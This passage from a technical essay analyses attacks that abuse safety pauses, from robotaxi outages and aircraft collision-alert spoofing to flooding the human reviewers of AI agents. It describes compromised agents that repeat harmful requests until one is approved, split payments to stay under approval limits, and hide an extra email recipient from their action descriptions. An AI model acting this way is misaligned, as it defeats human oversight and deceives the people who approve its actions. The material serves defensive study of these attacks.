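| 250 cars, a request every 5 minutes | 1.7 minutes | about 60 |

Cutting the requests to a third reduces the number of stopped cars by about nine-tenths, because it also removes the queue. In the worst case, cars in cities with working traffic lights also wait 7.4 minutes for an answer, because the same employees handle their requests. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, agents that shared a guard model had the same problem.

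Waymo chose to reduce the requests. It is giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. The company also paused the service during the outage, told cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

The requests may not have been the only cause. CBS News reports that mobile coverage also failed, which cut the cars off from their base. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have pulled over without a connection but regulators had required one. If he is right, fewer requests would solve only part of the problem, because a car that needs permission to pull over will stay in its lane whenever the network is down.

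A lost connection may also have caused at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis to stop in traffic in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Some passengers hesitated to get out because of the heavy traffic, and local media reported that some were stuck for nearly two hours. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese column written a hundred days later, states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot, and that several rear-end collisions followed.

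Baidu hasn't confirmed this. It still hadn't disclosed the cause in September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that cars were running again in some outer districts. One passenger, however, recalled customer service mentioning a network fault. According to ifeng, the final draft of China's new standard requires a vehicle's onboard system to handle a lost connection.

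No one has shown that either event was an attack. But both suggest that an attacker who wanted to stop a fleet would do better to target something all the cars depend on than to stop them one at a time with traffic cones.

### False and silenced alerts in aircraft

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, warns airline pilots about nearby aircraft. If a collision seems possible, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. It uses fixed rules, without machine learning, and operates independently of air traffic control.

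CISA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, describes two attacks. In the first, an attacker with suitable radio equipment transmits false locations, which makes nonexistent aircraft appear on the display and may trigger unnecessary collision-avoidance advisories. In the second, an attacker impersonates a ground station and sets the system to its lowest sensitivity, which disables those advisories. The second attack works only on transponders built to an older standard.

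Both attacks need a transmitter within radio range. CISA considers them unlikely outside a laboratory because they require very specific conditions, and it knew of no public case. The second attack uses a method that the image research doesn't cover. It leaves the score alone and switches off the response, so improving the score wouldn't help. Any command that can change a trigger's sensitivity needs at least as much protection as the trigger's inputs.

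Airlines can fix the ground-station attack by upgrading the transponder or moving to a newer collision-avoidance system, but CISA lists no mitigation for the false aircraft. An upgraded transponder can reject a command. False aircraft are harder to block because a collision-avoidance system has to react to aircraft it has never encountered before. An AI agent that reads emails from strangers has a similar problem, but it can often check an official record before it stops, while a pilot may have only seconds.

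In its severity ratings, CISA also reverses the integrity and availability labels that Ledda and colleagues gave the two directions of attack. It rates the false aircraft (6.1 out of 10) as a harm to integrity, since the display shows something untrue, and the disabled advisories (8.2) mainly as a loss of availability, since the pilots lose the warning system. Anyone comparing severity ratings should therefore check whether "availability" refers to the machine or to its warning system.

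### Voting among sensors in a plant

Engineers can't easily make a plant verify a stranger's identity either, but they choose its sensors and can install several. For example, a reactor might have three thermometers and a safety controller that shuts the process down if the temperature is too high. The designer has to decide how many thermometers must agree to trigger a shutdown. Suppose each has a 1% chance of reporting a dangerous temperature when there is none and a 1% chance of missing a real one, and that their errors are independent.

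| Rule for shutting down | False shutdowns | Missed dangers | Sensors an attacker must control to force a shutdown | Sensors an attacker must control to prevent one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 2.97% | 0.0001% | 1 | 3 |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 0.0001% | 2.97% | 3 | 1 |

If k of N sensors must agree to trigger a shutdown, an attacker needs to control k of them to force one and N − k + 1 to prevent one. The two numbers add up to N + 1, so changing k makes one attack harder and the other easier, as moving a threshold does. Adding sensors can make both harder. If three of five sensors must agree, for example, the attacker needs three for either attack.

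This advantage disappears if the attacker can reach all the sensors at once. If three thermometers report over one network connection, an attacker with access to that connection can falsify all three readings. Several neural networks reading the same data have the same weakness, as the tests of the maintenance agent showed. Sensors that measure different things, such as temperature and pressure, are harder to falsify together, but their readings are also harder to compare.

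The arithmetic is the same whether the sensors feed a fixed limit or a learned score. Engineers and attackers can both calculate exactly which reading will cause a shutdown if the limit is fixed, but they have to search for it if the system uses a learned score.

Voting is less useful to a car at a dark traffic light, because radar can't detect whether the light is on. Waymo's outage information is closer to a second vote, because it doesn't depend on the car's cameras. If a car proceeds without asking only when its cameras see a dark signal and the outage information covers that area, an attacker has to falsify both. Voting doesn't help against the cone, because every sensor may report it correctly.

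### Limited operation and limits on simultaneous stops

A false alarm does less harm, whatever caused it, if the car limits its driving instead of stopping. The car might slow down, avoid left turns or drive to the next parking space, so an attacker who sets off the trigger delays the car without blocking a lane. This works only if the parts needed for limited driving still work. A car that really has lost track of its position may not be able to pull over safely, so the developer needs a separate response for that case.

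Regulators have begun to apply the same idea to whole companies. California could once only suspend or revoke a permit. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rules of April 2026, which let the state instead restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speed, or the weather in which it operates. In November 2026, the state ordered Waymo off freeways after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The order didn't cover other roads.

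Limited operation still handles each car separately, which isn't enough when cars block one another. Stanford CIS noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the San Francisco outage, so somebody might have to free one car before another could move. An operator could limit how many cars may stop in traffic lanes in one district, and any further cars would have to find a place off the road.

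If the danger is real and affects every car, such a limit keeps some of them driving when they should stop. It also needs a working connection to count the stopped cars, and a lost connection may be what stopped them. A cap on the number of cars in a district avoids this second problem because it applies before anything goes wrong. Cruise halved its fleet in August 2023, at the request of California's regulator, after its cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections. In the invented example above, halving the fleet in the affected city reduces the number of stopped cars from about 300 to about 60. The drawback is that the city has fewer rides every day to protect against an event that may happen once in several years.

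California's new rules require companies to report whether an immobilisation involved several of their vehicles at once, but don't limit simultaneous stops. The reports would at least let the regulator tell a shared cause from a run of separate faults. After the blackout, Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that regulators should require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake, which could take out power, roads and mobile coverage together.

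The rules also now let local emergency officials send a company an electronic order to keep its vehicles out of an area, and the company must direct any cars already there to leave within two minutes. Such an order could have helped the firefighters in San Francisco. But a forged one could empty a district of robotaxis, so the company has to verify the sender and still meet the two-minute deadline.

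## Keeping human reviewers able to judge the pauses they receive

When Waymo's cars in San Francisco sent more requests than its remote staff could handle, the cars waited where they were. Overloaded reviewers of an agent's actions can instead approve requests without reading them. An attacker who can only force pauses may then get a dangerous action approved, even though the trigger paused it.

### How false pauses hide real ones

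Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a day, of which 10 are dangerous. The trigger pauses 90% of the dangerous tasks and 1% of the safe ones. Each pause is an escalation, which passes the decision to a person. The reviewers therefore receive 9 real dangers and about 100 false alarms a day. An attacker then adds 900 more false alarms.

The table measures losses in reviews and is based on the assumption that one missed danger is as bad as 50 reviews. The hours are calculated at 12 alerts an hour, the rate that *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) uses for security analysts.

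| | No attack | 900 false pauses added |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses a day | 109 | 1,009 |
| Real dangers among them | 9 | 9 |
| Share of pauses that are real | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Reviewers' time | 9 hours | 84 hours |
| Cost of reviewing every pause | 109 | 1,009 |
| Loss that reviewing prevents | 450 | 450 |

Reviewing pauses is worthwhile only if more than 2% of them are real. Before the attack, it clearly is. Afterwards, as with the malware scanner flooded with harmless files, an operator trying to minimize costs would approve every paused task without review, and missed dangers would rise from 1 a day to 10. The attacker can cause this without changing the score of any dangerous task. About 340 false pauses would have been enough to lower the share of real ones to 2%.

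This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every danger they see. If they recognise only half, reviewing is worthwhile only above 4%, and the attacker needs about 116 false pauses instead of 340. Anything that makes reviewers less careful therefore reduces the number of false pauses an attacker needs. *RADAMS* (2021) calls flooding attacks of this kind informational denial-of-service, because they use up attention instead of computing power.

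### A simulated reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled how a tiring reviewer affects safety. He labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take: 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the rest. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first C reviews. After ℓ reviews, where ℓ is greater than C,

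reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 · (ℓ − C)

With C at 25, the reviewer catches 80% of dangers at the 35th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. The formula doesn't account for rest or recovery.

Turan then varied the share of actions that went to this reviewer. With C at 25, the safest setting escalated 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Escalating everything let 57% of the dangerous ones through, because the reviewer was exhausted for much of the list. With C at 50, the safest setting escalated 72% of actions.

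Those percentages would be a poor guide for a real system because two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous or needed approval, whereas only one in a thousand tasks is dangerous for the agent in the example above. Escalating 64% of that agent's tasks would mean 6,400 reviews a day.

In the flooding test, an attacker hides one malicious action behind harmless filler actions. One policy escalates 88% of routine actions and the other 26%. After 50 fillers, the attack succeeds 40% of the time under the first policy and never under the second. Both figures follow from the formula. Under the first policy, 44 fillers reach the reviewer, so the malicious action is the 45th review, when the reviewer's reliability is 60%. Under the second, only 13 do, so the reviewer is still fresh. Past about 100 fillers, the second policy also begins to fail, and by about 250 the attack succeeds 80% of the time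 under either.

No person took part in these tests. Turan acknowledges this and presents the results as a reason to run a human study. The flooding figures also apply only when the malicious action reaches the reviewer. A threshold high enough to escalate only 26% of routine actions lets more of the dangerous ones run without review.

### Asking about everything, nothing or some things

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) studied the approval requests that agents send before they pay money, delete files or email outsiders. The approvers were either simulated or language models. In the paper's version of flooding, a compromised agent keeps making harmful requests until one is approved. This always worked when there was no limit on requests.

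They then allowed one open request per session and three per user, merged identical repeats, capped each session at six calls a minute and locked the agent out after three refusals. Flooding still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials. Repeated tries explain this far better than fatigue does. If an approver misses a type of alteration 20% of the time, an attacker with three tries has a 49% chance of success (1 − 0.8³). Getting that below 10% would require a miss rate of no more than about 3.5%.

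In a separate simulation that did include fatigue, each request in a ten-task session made the approver more likely to accept the next. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time when the system never asked for approval, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees.

This result is consistent with Turan's finding that escalating everything was worse than escalating less, because the two simulations compare different rates of escalation. Turan compares escalating everything with a setting in the middle. Escalating nothing would be the worst choice in his simulation as well, since every dangerous action would run.

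Of the 31 percentage points, 25 came from actions that the system allowed without asking, and only 6 from requests that the approver wrongly accepted. Asking less therefore helps only if the system still asks about the dangerous actions. The ranking of the policies also changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the narrow advantage of 31% over 35% means little.

An attacker will also try to stay below whatever limit triggers a question. In one test, the agent split a payment into pieces too small to need approval. This always worked until Kodathala and colleagues added a limit on the total paid over a period of time, and it never worked after that.

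Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 15 of 21 commercial agent systems ask users for approval during a task. Developers can't count on their tools to limit how many of these requests are open at once. Kodathala and colleagues could measure flooding in seven of the frameworks that developers use to build agents, and none had a cap on open requests. In five, a single step by the model could open 20 at once.

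### What real reviewers do

Reports from real users suggest that this overload exists, though they don't show how fatigue grows with the number of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user what the command would do. Most of the reports involve no attacker. They also don't show how often review fails, because nobody counted the prompts that users answered correctly.

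Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, and spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision. Eighteen requests is a short session, so these results suggest that even fresh reviewers make mistakes.

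Another group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, setting each to "always allow", "always ask" or "never allow". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the group still approved 67% of the extra actions it was asked about, so fewer requests did not make these people more careful. However, Yan assigned some of this group later and not at random. The extra actions could also look useful. For example, 88% of the people who were asked about every action let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, so some approvals may have been deliberate.

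In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth to 0.79 in the latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. But Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code, which may have improved enough to make approving more of it reasonable.

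Older research is mixed on whether false alarms make people less responsive. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites studies in which frequent false alarms lowered operators' trust and made them respond more slowly or less often. But in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether they were more or less reliable, and some earlier driving studies also found similar compliance at different false alarm rates. None of this research tested an attacker flooding reviewers, so the size of the effect Turan simulated remains unknown.

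Reviewers may not notice when their judgment gets worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault, so an operator shouldn't rely on asking reviewers whether they are coping.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. In the example above, planting ten cases a day would add about 9% to the normal workload and, after 30 days, would show the share of dangers missed to within about five percentage points. The planted cases must be harmless if approved and must resemble real dangers closely enough that reviewers can't learn to spot them.

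The same paper suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay constant. This requires measuring the time reviewers spend actively reading. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this probably reflects a longer queue rather than more careful work.

### What the request shows

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve the wrong thing if the attacker writes the request. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, the user asked an agent to email a report to the boss. The compromised agent added a hidden copy to an outside address and left it out of its description. All 15 language models acting as approvers accepted the description. When a separate program that the agent couldn't alter listed the actual recipients, all 15 refused.

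The models caught 98% of all the attacks in this test, up from 30%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the fuller display revealed placeholder text in the test emails. These figures apply to automated approvers. A simulated person who believed whatever the agent wrote did better with the fuller display only when the display left out the agent's explanation entirely.

The same rule would help with forced pauses. If a notice in a document stopped the agent, the system should use its own data to show the reviewer who wrote the notice and what the official record lists. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary has to repeat the investigation or guess.

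### Limits on each source

The 2% calculation treats all 1,009 pauses as one pool. If the operator can separate out the attacker's 900, the other 109 are still worth reviewing. Suppose all 900 come from one account and the operator reviews at most 20 a day from any account. The reviewers then receive 129 pauses, of which 7% are real. The attacker would need 18 accounts to push the share of real pauses below 2%, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to obtain accounts.

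The system should count each pause against whoever supplied the text or data that caused it. If it counts pauses against the task's owner instead, an outsider can use up that person's allowance by planting notices in their documents.

Items over the limit also need a rule. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes a system that asks a person before an agent signs certain documents and treats an unanswered request as a refusal. An attacker can't then get a signature by waiting for an overloaded reviewer to miss the deadline, but legitimate requests that go unanswered are refused too.

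A permanent exception takes less of reviewers' time but is riskier. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and that no system they examined had a principled way to narrow it again. The exceptions that security teams add to silence false alarms also accumulate and persist, according to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026). An exception added during a flood should therefore have an expiry date.

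Turan proposes that a guard could learn its threshold from what reviewers approve and reject. This would save work, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or deadline pressure instead of trust. An attacker could also send harmless requests of one kind until the guard stopped asking about them, and then send a harmful one.

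### Grouping similar pauses

If the same false notice appears in 900 documents and causes 900 pauses, a reviewer can investigate it once. But the attacker may make a harmful task look like one of these. A reviewer who checks 30 of the 900 pauses at random and approves the rest has only about a 3% chance of checking the harmful one. It is safer for the reviewer to decide only whether the notice is false. If it is, the system can score each task again without the notice and keep holding any that still exceed the threshold. This takes extra computing and works only if the system recorded what caused each pause.

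Zhong and colleagues' file system holds an agent's changes in a separate area and shows the user the combined result at the end of the session, so most commands don't need individual approval. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The system still has to ask before an agent reads a password or key, since nobody can undo a leak. Safety also depends more on the final review. In 3 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents didn't undo the harmful changes themselves, so the user had to notice them in the list of changes.

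### A jump in the pause rate as a warning

The flood of pauses is itself evidence of an attack. If ordinary pauses occurred independently, the daily total in the example would almost always stay within about 30 of 109. If an alarm were set at 140, the attacker could add about 30 pauses a day without triggering it, and 6.5% of pauses would still be real.

Real pauses tend to cluster, however, as they did in the San Francisco power cut. If an operator raises the alarm level to tolerate such days, an attacker can cause similar surges without setting off the alarm. An attacker can also add pauses gradually. If the alarm compares each day with recent days, a rise of 5% a day may never set it off, yet it takes the total from 109 to 450 in about a month, when only 2% of pauses are real. The operator should therefore also compare the rate with a fixed period before the rise, and check it for each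 source as well as overall, as with ConfGuard's engines.

Once the alarm sounds, raising the trigger's threshold or approving the backlog in bulk would let real dangers through unreviewed, which is what the flood was meant to achieve. Stopping everything would turn the attack into a denial of service. A narrower response is to find what the new pauses have in common, hold the tasks that depend on it, and keep reviewers on the rest. This delays some legitimate work whenever the surge has an innocent cause, and it requires someone on duty to investigate the surge.
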